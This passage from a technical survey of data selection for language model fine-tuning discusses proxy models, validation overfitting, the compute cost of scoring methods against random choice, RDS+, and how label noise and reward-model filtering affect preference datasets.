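Another of their experiments suggests that the grouping has a modest effect. Replacing the groups of similar examples with random groups lowered the average score by 1.3 points with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the WizardLM pool.

### Small proxies and larger models

RAISE and HARP run their trials on the model they are going to train. Jha and colleagues use a smaller model, which works only if the same data help both. That can fail when the larger model can already do things the smaller one can't. The search might then choose simple sums, which lower the smaller model's loss a lot but don't improve the larger model, over difficult proofs that would improve the larger model but barely help the smaller one.

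*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have systematically tested whether data choices based on small training runs also work for larger models. It compares the problem to choosing training settings such as the learning rate, where the best values for a small model often work poorly for a large one. It also cites a proof that the ideal ratio of factual text to web text can shift as models grow.

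The experiments are more encouraging, at least for modest differences in size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's selection greatly outperformed random data on two language tasks. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute fell to a quarter of the larger model's. But fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so the same margin may not apply.

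*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that larger proxies selected better data in four model families, though in a few cases the proxy's selection gave better results than the larger model's own. Chang and colleagues got better results when they selected data for Qwen2-7B with that model itself than with Llama-2-7B, a proxy of the same size from another family. They also used proxies of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to select data for models of 70 billion or more from the same family, and training on the selected subsets matched or beat training on the full pool.

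Jha and colleagues' comparison is less consistent. With their main DQN configuration, replacing the 600-million-parameter proxy with one of 125 million lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on ANLI, 5 on GooglePlay and 6 on MetaHate. But PPO with a warm start scored 88.0 on MetaHate with the small proxy (the figure in the table above) and only 73.1 with the large one. A 15-point gap in the unexpected direction suggests that the search is unstable, which makes it hard to measure the effect of proxy size.

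### Overfitting the validation set

A search that tries many subsets will find some that score well by luck. Suppose 100 subsets would each produce a model with a true accuracy of 65%, and each model answers its own set of 280 validation questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the best of the 100 will probably score about 72%, and the search will pick that subset even though it is no better than the others.

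In practice, every trial uses the same questions, so some of the luck affects all subsets alike, but the rule can also adapt to those particular questions. CLIMB-Disc tests 1,600 sets over 50 rounds. RAISE computes a reward after every update in every round, using 256 to 299 validation questions per benchmark. Both mostly use loss, which is less noisy than accuracy because it also reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

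All three papers report final results on separate test questions, so a validation score that is high by chance does not directly inflate those results, but overfitting to the validation data still leads to a worse subset.

Lv and colleagues provide some evidence that their rule generalizes beyond its validation set. Models trained with GSM8K as the validation task also beat those from competing selection methods on MathQA, another mathematics dataset, and on MMLU's college mathematics questions.

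HARP's adjustment towards the average reduces the effect of luck only for leaves it has not tested, because a tested leaf keeps its measured score, however lucky. Only 299 of the 2,830 validation questions are for ARC, so a gain of a few points on ARC could easily be noise. Repeating the trial for the highest-scoring leaves, with a new random seed and fresh questions, would catch many of these errors and take a small fraction of the search's compute.

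## The cost of selecting, and the comparison with random choice

A selection method has to score every example in the pool, including the ones the model will never train on. If the budget limits only the number of training examples, this work is free. Yin and Rush count it by letting K limit computing operations instead:

cost of training on S + cost of scoring all of D ≤ K

Selecting fewer examples reduces the share of the budget spent on training, but not the share spent on scoring the candidates. Random choice needs no scoring, so the whole budget can go to training. A selection method is therefore worth using only if training on its examples gives better results than training on the larger random set that the same budget allows.

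### Counting in forward passes

Let the unit be one forward pass, in which the model processes an example without learning from it. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much computation, so each training example costs 3 units. Measuring perplexity costs 1 unit and computing a gradient costs 3. With a pool of 100,000 examples of similar length, one pass of training on everything costs 300,000 units. Selecting 5,000 examples and training on them once costs:

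| Scoring method | Scoring | Training | Total | Random examples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Perplexity | 100,000 | 15,000 | 115,000 | 38,333 |
| Gradients | 300,000 | 15,000 | 315,000 | More than the whole pool |
| Gradients from a proxy a tenth of the size | 30,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 |

To justify the computation spent on selection, the 5,000 examples chosen by perplexity have to outperform 38,333 random ones. Gradient scoring with the full-sized model takes more computation than training on the entire pool, so it can't save any on a single task. If a proxy model a tenth of the size does the gradient scoring, the chosen examples only have to outperform three times as many random ones.

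Training for several passes makes scoring relatively cheaper. If scoring takes s units per example, the proxy is r times smaller than the final model, and training takes E passes, then

equivalent random share = selected share + s / (3 × r × E)

Perplexity scoring takes as much compute as training on another 33% of the pool if training makes one pass over the data, or another 11% if it makes three.

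The figure of 3 units is too low for LESS, which also needs a warm-up and computes gradients at several checkpoints. Yin and Rush estimate that scoring their pool with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 8.27 × 10¹⁸ operations with LESS and 1.53 × 10¹⁸ with perplexity, which puts LESS at about 5.4 units per example. An embedding model with 220 million parameters takes about 0.03 units, and BM25 takes almost no compute.

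### Results from 600 training runs

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models to find out which selection methods improve results enough to justify their compute. They used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and trained each for one pass on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of 95.7 million tokens. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed the instructions in its prompts. They averaged each result over three or five seeds. For all perplexity and gradient scoring they used a 7-billion-parameter model, whatever the size of the final model.

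When Yin and Rush counted only the computation used for training, LESS gave the best results and perplexity came closest to it. When they also counted the computation used to score the data, BM25 and embeddings gave the best results for the total computation with the 7-billion-parameter model. They were still the better choice at 13 billion parameters, although perplexity came close once the subset was larger than 5% of the tokens. Perplexity and LESS justified their extra computation only at 70 billion parameters, again with subsets above 5%.

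Yin and Rush fitted a curve to these results to estimate where each method starts to pay:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − e^(−λ C / C_full))

P₀ is the score before fine-tuning, P_max is the highest score the model can reach, C is the total computation used for scoring and training, C_full is the computation needed to train on the full pool, and λ measures how quickly a method's score improves with computation. By extrapolation from the curves for 7 and 13 billion parameters, perplexity scoring is estimated to be worth its computation when the final model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient scoring when it is about 10 times the size.

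These ratios are rough. The runs with the 70-billion-parameter model support the figure of 10, but the figure of 5 refers to a model with 35 billion parameters, and Yin and Rush trained none near that size. Because C includes scoring, the formula also predicts better performance as soon as the data has been scored, before the model has trained on anything. Fitting P₀ separately for each method can compensate for this, but P₀ then no longer describes the untrained model.

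Reusing the stored gradients for several tasks also reduces the computation per task. If 20 tasks share the 300,000 units in the example above, each uses 15,000 for scoring and 15,000 for training. Those 30,000 units would otherwise be enough to train on 10,000 random examples. In the experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model and MMLU, LESS matched the best results for the same computation when 10 tasks shared the gradients, and surpassed them with 20. It needed fewer tasks in some other settings, and five were enough with the 13-billion-parameter model and IFEval.

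### Different data for different budgets

Yin and Rush hold the scoring methods fixed and change the budget. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, argue that the budget should affect which examples a method chooses. They write the problem with two levels:

choose the subset m that minimises validation loss(θ), where θ = Train(m, C)

The inner level trains a model on m for exactly C example uses, and the outer level changes m to improve the result. A use means training on one example once. If C is 20,000, the model could train on 1,000 examples 20 times each or 500 examples 40 times each, so the method chooses how many examples to use as well as which ones.

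The direct version of CADS (Computational budget-Aware Data Selection) gives every example a probability of being included. It draws several subsets, trains a model on each, and raises the probabilities of examples in subsets that led to a low validation loss. With five subsets, each update of the probabilities takes five complete training runs.

A faster version avoids these runs by updating a single model and the probabilities together, using the objective

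validation loss + α × (training loss on m − l(|m|))²

Here l(|m|) estimates the training loss a model could reach within the budget on a subset of size |m|. Wan and colleagues fit it to measurements at a few sizes. The penalty, with weight α, discourages a model that has learned its subset better or worse than the budget would allow. But l depends only on the number of examples, and a model takes longer to fit 500 mislabelled examples than 500 clean ones, so the estimate may be wrong for the subsets the method needs to compare.

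The image experiments show the effect of the budget most clearly. Wan and colleagues divided 45,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into five groups of 9,000, with noise levels from 0% to 90%. With a budget of 90,000 image uses, enough for ten passes over the clean group, CADS chose almost only clean images. With 225,000 uses, it also included the group with 22.5% noise, apparently because new images with some noise were more useful than a twenty-fifth pass over the clean ones. CADS reached 57.1% accuracy at the small budget and 67.2% at the large one, compared with 56.3% and 65.1% for training on the clean group alone.

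They then tried instruction data with GPT-2, using 1,000 examples with answers from GPT-4 as the better source and 9,000 ordinary Alpaca examples as the other. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better:

| Training data | 10,000 uses | 20,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 50,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better source only | 8.01 | 8.02 | 8.21 | 8.87 |
| Both sources in full | 8.26 | 8.01 | 7.90 | 7.77 |
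| CADS | 8.01 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.77 |

The small, better source is the best choice at 10,000 uses and the worst at 50,000, by which point the model has trained on each example from that source 50 times. This supports the paper's main argument. CADS itself adds little. It ties with the better simple option at both ends of the range and leads by 0.09 and 0.05 in the middle.

The paper's headline gain of 14.42 points also comes from images. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures, CADS scored 44.15% starting from 20% of the data, while uniform sampling at 20% scored 29.73%. Uniform sampling at 60% scored 39.70%, 4.5 points below CADS. In a larger language test with 13 instruction datasets, CADS reached perplexities between 6.90 and 6.97, compared with 7.39 to 7.90 for uniform sampling. Neither language experiment tested whether the models answered questions better.

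The budget C does not include the search for the subset. Wan and colleagues put the total compute at (5/A + 2γ) times that of one training run on the full dataset, where A is the number of times the selection is reused and γ is below 1. A selection used once therefore takes at least as much compute as five full training runs. The paper gives the multiplier after five uses as 2γ, but the formula gives 1 + 2γ, which is more than one full run. CADS chooses data to suit a training budget, but it would violate Yin and Rush's constraint at any budget below the compute needed for full training.

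### Random choice in 2024

Many papers on selection compare their method with training on the full pool or on a single random subset. Two 2024 studies tested existing methods more thoroughly against random choice and found few reliable gains.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random subsets of 10,000 examples and compared them with six selection methods, including LESS and IFD. They used two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 with a million examples and WildChat with 440,000 English conversations, and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B. The scores are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following:

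| Pool and model | Five random subsets | Best selection method | LESS | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 55.1 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 53.1 |

Testing six methods in four settings gives 24 comparisons. A method no different from random choice would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random subsets, so about four of the 24 results should do so by luck, and five did. About four should also fall below the worst random subset by luck, but ten did. Overall, these methods were more likely to do harm than good.

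Xia, Yu and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random choice. But their tests seem to pool scores from different benchmarks, some near 35 and others near 80, so they could hardly detect a difference of one or two points.

The comparison was also unfair to LESS, which needs examples of a target task. Xia, Yu and colleagues instead gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool. Their result shows that LESS is a poor general-purpose selector, but not that it fails when given examples of a target task.

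The kinds of examples that scored highest may explain why ranking by quality did badly on mixed pools. Examples with the highest loss tended to have long answers to simple prompts, and the examples IFD chose from OpenHermes had very short prompts. Xia, Yu and colleagues tried dividing the pool into clusters and taking the highest-scoring examples from each. With Llama 3, this raised the average for selection by loss from 47.6 to 52.5, about level with random choice. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality in large pools, and that random choice does well because it keeps the pool's natural variety.

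Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, trained LLaMA-7B on data selected from smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They compared AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and choosing the longest answers with three random draws, across more than 60 combinations of pool, method and budget. Only DEITA consistently beat random choice on length-corrected AlpacaEval. The ranking also changed with the budget. On Dolly, a pool of human-written examples, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller budget would have led to the wrong choice for the larger one. They judged each model on 300 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and some of these reversals may be noise.

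The results also depended on the benchmark. Random subsets did worst on MMLU but were competitive on the average of a wider set of benchmarks. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions, but their results hardly correlated at the smallest budget and correlated almost negatively at the largest.

Diddee and Ippolito also recorded the costs in dollars. Scoring the 52,000 Alpaca examples with IFD took 855 minutes of rented computing time and cost $111, and scoring them with DEITA took 260 minutes and cost $34. Training on all of Alpaca took 120 minutes and cost about $16. On their largest pool, full training cost $216. Scoring that pool with DEITA was cheaper, at $130, but scoring it with IFD cost $427. On all four pools, grading by ChatGPT, as in AlpaGasus, cost less than full training.

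### RDS+ on millions of examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested selection on a pool of 5.8 million examples and found one method that clearly beat random choice. This was RDS+, which averages a model's hidden states over all L tokens of an example. Token i has the weight

w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens have more weight because the model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the first token contains no information about the rest of the text. RDS+ then picks candidates by the round-robin rule, cycling through the target examples. In an experiment with a pool of 200,000, the weighted average scored 46.4, an equally weighted average 45.8 and the last token alone 45.4.

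To build one dataset for several tasks, the method also selects examples for each task in turn. Ranking candidates by their average similarity to all tasks instead lowered the score from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities were higher for GSM8K questions than for chat prompts, so the average favoured examples that suited GSM8K.

Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests. In the first two columns of results, each test had its own selection of 10,000 examples. In the last, one selection of 326,000 served all seven:

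| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

With a larger pool, RDS+ and the small embedding model improved, while IFD and selection by perplexity got worse. Selecting 10,000 examples keeps the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million. Selecting with a good score yields better matches from a larger pool, but the pool also contains more of the extreme examples that a flawed score ranks too highly.

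Most of the gain from RDS+ came from two tests, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. In the second column, RDS+ scored 33.9 on GSM8K and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while unbalanced random choice scored 17.4 and 15.1. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers, because the test was the original version, which does not correct for length. On the other five tests, RDS+ led by an average of 2.7 points.

Plain random choice was also easy to beat because about 94% of the pool came from the FLAN and Open Orca collections. Drawing equal numbers from each source requires no scoring, and at 326,000 examples it closed almost half the gap between plain random choice and RDS+. Balanced random choice is therefore a more useful baseline when the examples' sources are known.

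RDS+ has to process the whole pool, so its advantage under a compute budget depends on the size of the selection. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 hours on one GPU to score a pool of 4.8 million examples, while training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour. Scoring would be a poor use of time for such a small subset. They found it worthwhile from about 326,000 selected examples, or 6% of the larger pool of 5.8 million. At that size, RDS+ matched training on the whole larger pool (50.9 against 50.8), and by their formula it used about 39% as much total computation. The formula appears to count two forward passes per pool example where one should be enough, so the real saving may be larger.

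A smaller scoring model would further reduce the compute needed for selection. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues used eight models to select data and trained eight models on each selection. Data selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 62.4 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 63.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Unlike gradient scores, RDS+ seems to work when the scoring model is from a different family than the model being trained.

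### Later gains and fair comparisons

Later studies have reported further gains over random choice. H-MSAE and ranking by answer divergence both beat random choice in tests with several seeds. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* reports beating RDS+ by 1.4 to 1.5 points on a pool of two million examples, where RDS+ did slightly worse than training on the full pool. The title of Xia, Yu and colleagues' paper, which says random selection is "almost all you need", is therefore too strong as a general rule.

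But these comparisons fix the number of examples, not the total computation. Answer divergence requires the model to write five answers to every prompt in the pool. Writing a token takes about as much computation as a forward pass over it, so if the answers are as long as the pool's own, scoring takes the equivalent of about five forward passes per example. One pass of training takes the equivalent of three. Someone training a single model could instead use that computation to train on the whole pool, with some left over. The gains are still useful to someone who will train many models on the selected data, or who needs a small dataset for another reason.

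A fair comparison under a compute budget gives the random baseline as much extra computation as the other method spends on scoring, and accounts for the number of training tokens. Xia, Yu and colleagues found that choosing the longest examples within each cluster of data from OpenHermes gave Llama 3 an average score of 56.2, higher than all five random subsets and all six selection methods. The longer examples also gave the model more text to train on, and Qwen2 did not benefit from them.

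Several seeds are necessary because scores vary so much between random subsets. With Llama 3, the scores for the five OpenHermes subsets had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If a method were as good as random choice and each had a single run, the difference in their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and a lead of 2 points would not be unusual. With three runs each, that standard deviation falls to about 0.75. Each random run needs a newly drawn subset because retraining on the same subset measures only part of the variation. Ivison and colleagues drew three subsets for their random baselines but trained only once on each RDS+ selection, which is enough to support a ten-point lead but not a one-point lead.

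Nayak and colleagues used three seeds and five budgets, and found that targeted selection helped most with small subsets. As the budget grew, random subsets often matched or beat those chosen by popular methods. They also tested the model without fine-tuning, a baseline that many papers leave out, and in some settings even the best selection did not improve on it.

Results from one pool may not hold on another. On the 5.8-million-example pool, Ivison and colleagues used prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat questions, as the target examples for RDS+ instead of examples of the real tasks. The average score fell only from 50.9 to 50.4, and they concluded that a good general target set can replace examples of the real tasks. They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a pool built from the Tulu 3 sources. RDS+ scored 76.1 with examples of the real tasks and 67.3 with Arena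 Hard, while balanced random choice scored 74.7.

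## Measuring a whole preference dataset: size, label noise and contrast

A preference pair can have a clear prompt and two well-written answers and still do harm, because its label may name the wrong one. The scores for SFT data do not check for this. Measures that describe a preference dataset as a whole help someone decide which public dataset to use, or whether more labels are worth paying for. Five are in use:

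- Gain per doubling is the rise in a reward model's held-out accuracy when the number of training pairs doubles.
- Noise tolerance is the share of its accuracy that a reward model keeps after someone deliberately swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fraction of the pairs.
- Contrast is how much the two answers in a pair differ, usually measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
- Annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators pick the same answer.
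- Reward-model agreement is the share of pairs in which a separately trained reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

Shen and colleagues were the first to compare preference datasets systematically, in 2024, using the first three measures. They used four datasets: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared answers from Anthropic's models; UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers from other models; LMSYS, in which people voted between chatbots; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on harmful requests. On each dataset, they trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

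### Size

SafeRLHF had the highest gain per doubling of the data, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from extra data than the smaller models. HH-RLHF is much more repetitive than SafeRLHF. A reward model reached 95% of its final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but needed at least half of the SafeRLHF pairs to do the same.

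These accuracies come from held-out pairs of the same dataset. On RewardBench, which uses different prompts, adding pairs usually didn't raise the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. At every size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, and 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a preference dataset should report how much better a reward model performs when trained on all of it than on 10% to 25% of it.

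Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, found a similar effect in language models trained with DPO. From the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, they kept only the 6,000 prompts to which InsTag gave the most tags. After training on this subset, Llama 3 8B's answers received an average score of 6.72 from a separate reward model, compared with 6.00 after training on the full dataset. But the same selection lowered the score of phi-2, a smaller model, from 5.63 to 4.38, and the benchmark has no random subset of 6,000 prompts for comparison.

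### Why reward models tolerate random errors

A short calculation explains how reward models could keep 79% to 95% of their best accuracy after Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and each label then flips with probability p. A label names A if the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the annotator preferred B and it did:

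observed preference = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

With p = 0.3, the factor 1 − 2p is 0.4, so every preference moves 60% of the way towards an even split. A preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54. For any p below 0.5, both stay above one half and in the same order.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and shows that the best possible reward model for noisy labels predicts exactly these weakened preferences. In Bradley-Terry terms, the margin for the first pair falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Accuracy stays the same but confidence falls, which matches the probabilities near 0.5 that Shen and colleagues observed.

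The argument assumes there is enough data to estimate the weakened preference. Distinguishing 0.54 from 0.5 takes about six times as many labels as distinguishing 0.6 from 0.5, because the difference is 0.4 times as large and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. For this purpose, 100,000 labels with 30% random flips carry about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. Noise therefore has an effect similar to reducing the number of labels, which tends to matter less for a large, repetitive dataset than for a small one.

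Flips also compound with errors already in the data. If a fifth of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random leaves 38% wrong, and the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.24. HH-RLHF kept the smallest share of its accuracy with three of the four base models, although its repetition should have protected it. Shen and colleagues suspect its labels were noisier from the start.

The percentages also make the models look more robust than they are, since guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of 55%, so the model has lost 15 of the 20 points that separated it from guessing.

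Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is an even less reliable sign of clean labels. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the flips made an overconfident model more cautious. Even a useless model that always predicts 0.5 has a calibration error of zero.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured what flips do to the answers a user would see. They flipped labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-5 compare the results with the SFT model's ordinary answers. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 20 answers from the SFT model, and in the other, DPO trained the model directly. These are the win rates:

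| Model and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, best of 20 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, best of 20 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the larger reward model lost less than 2 points and the smaller one lost 8. With 40% flipped, the smaller reward model chose answers worse than the SFT model's ordinary ones. The acceptable amount of label noise therefore depends on the reward model as well as the data.

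Wang, Liu and colleagues also propose a loss that corrects for flips. For a margin m, it is

loss = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], where a = p/(1 − p)

Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's predictions, since those labels are assumed to be probably wrong. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.8% to 85.6%. Nobody knows the true p of a real dataset, but Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm if every pair has one right answer. But if annotators really split 60 to 40 and the labels are clean, a loss set for 20% flips learns a preference of 67%, so it treats some real disagreement as noise.

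### Errors that point the same way

Random flips weaken every preference equally, but a habit shared by many annotators can reverse some preferences. Suppose 70% of careful annotators would prefer a short answer to a long one, but 30% of the annotators pick whichever answer is longer without reading closely. The short answer then gets only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the votes, so the long answer wins. This habit changes only 21% of the labels, because some of the careless annotators would have picked the long answer anyway. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels would change more of them but still leave the short answer ahead, with 58%.

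When the better answer is also the longer one, the same habit raises its share from 70% to 79%. The errors therefore consistently favor longer answers across the dataset, and training on more data from the same annotators only strengthens the reward model's bias toward length.

Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that differ from pair to pair, as long as every rate is below one half. The short answer in the example falls outside this limit, because turning 70% into 49% would take a flip rate of 52.5%. An experiment that flips labels at random, like Shen and colleagues' test, cannot show how robust a dataset is to errors of this kind.

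### Agreement between annotators

If a fraction q of annotators prefer answer A, two of them chosen at random agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The agreement rate is 82% for q = 0.9, 52% for q = 0.6 and never less than 50%. Shen and colleagues cite 76% agreement for a set of summaries, close to the 73% for InstructGPT.

Very different datasets can produce 73% agreement between two annotators. Every pair might have the same moderate split, with 84% of annotators on one side. Or everyone might agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, in which case more than half of the labelling budget was wasted. Or all annotators might share the same opinions but press the wrong button 16% of the time. Collecting several labels for a sample of pairs can separate the second case from the other two, because annotators agree on some of its pairs and split about evenly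 on the rest. Telling the first case from the third requires asking the same people again or having an expert check the answers.

High agreement among annotators does not prove that the labels are right. If they all favour long answers, they agree more often, and the dataset looks cleaner.

### Contrast between the answers

Shen and colleagues tested whether reward models benefit from training on pairs with clear differences, which seems sensible because annotators agree less when the two answers are close in quality. They treated pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 as highly informative and compared them with random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter reward model, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, but that alone is not a good reason to avoid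 it when training a larger reward model.

Embedding similarity is also a crude measure of how much a model can learn from a pair. A right and a wrong answer to 17 × 24 have almost the same embedding, while two equally good answers in different styles can have very different ones. The difference between the two answers' reward scores, called the margin, measures the difference in quality more closely, and people also use it to select individual pairs.

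### Checking labels with a reward model

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used reward scores to compare five open DPO datasets. Four are general (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), and the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming tasks. They trained each of eight models on every dataset, with the same settings across datasets, and averaged the results on 14 benchmarks. Every model had its best average when trained on TuluDPO, the largest general dataset, with about 270,000 pairs.

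FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, then scored every answer. In the four general datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often for code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to recognise. In HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero, and a language model acting as judge rated 35% of the prompts as average or worse. In most of the datasets, chosen answers scored higher when the prompts were better.

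Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as a sign of unreliable labels, but part of the disagreement must come from the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 labels are wrong and that the reward model is right about 80% of pairs, whether or not the label is. The pairs then divide as follows:

| | Reward model agrees with label | Reward model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 72 | 18 |
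| Label is wrong | 2 | 8 |

The reward model agrees with only 74% of the labels, although 90% are correct, and most of the labels it disagrees with are correct. With a reward model this accurate, 70% to 80% agreement could mean that anywhere from 0% to 17% of the labels are wrong.

Removing the rejected pairs can still help. It leaves 74 pairs with 2 wrong labels, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.7% but also discards 18 correctly labeled pairs. Flipping the rejected labels instead would raise the error rate to 20%, because every label would then match the reward model's prediction, including its mistakes.

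### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build a new mixture from all five datasets. They kept pairs with good or excellent prompts, dropped the easiest ones, and required the chosen answer to have the higher reward. They also removed the chosen answers with the lowest rewards, using a much stricter threshold for code, and deleted repeated prompts. This left 170,000 pairs.

The result was only slightly better than TuluDPO overall and worse at programming and following instructions. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that the filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning problems. They added mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 more pairs for following instructions, some with prompts of only average quality. The final version, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and produced the best average score for all eight models. Training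 the Llama model on UltraMix took 8 GPU hours instead of 11, not counting the time spent scoring the five datasets.

The table shows average scores for two models when Djuhera and colleagues left out parts of the recipe:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, reward filter | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
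| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, quality and task filters | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| First mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

None of the partial recipes for the mixture did as well as TuluDPO. When the reward filter was applied to single datasets, however, removing the pairs that FsfairX rejected raised the average score of both models by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five datasets. Pooling the datasets adds weaker material and changes the balance of tasks, and the filter doesn't fix either problem because it checks the order of the answers.

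Applying the reward filter alone to TuluDPO did at least as well as the elaborate first mixture, and accounts for between a third and a half of UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO. The rest of the lead is harder to explain, because the final steps did more than add 20,000 useful pairs. According to the paper's figures, the number of pairs from UltraFeedback fell from about 25,000 in the first mixture to 8,000 in the last. The comparisons also don't include a random subset of 190,000 TuluDPO pairs. Such a subset might do nearly as well as the whole dataset, which would make UltraMix's smaller size less of an achievement.

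### Removing or flipping suspect pairs

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways to clean preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version of four datasets and had a reward model that took no part in the cleaning score the answers. One group of methods uses a committee of six public reward models, and another relies on GPT-4o alone. The table gives some of the average rewards, which are comparable only within a column:

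| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o rejects, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reject, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reject, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reject, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
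| Low or excessive IFD, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |

Removing pairs that a majority of the committee rejected was the only method that improved the average reward on all four datasets. Only three of the 13 methods improved it on UltraFeedback. Selection by IFD, which does not use the rejected answer, lowered it on all four datasets.

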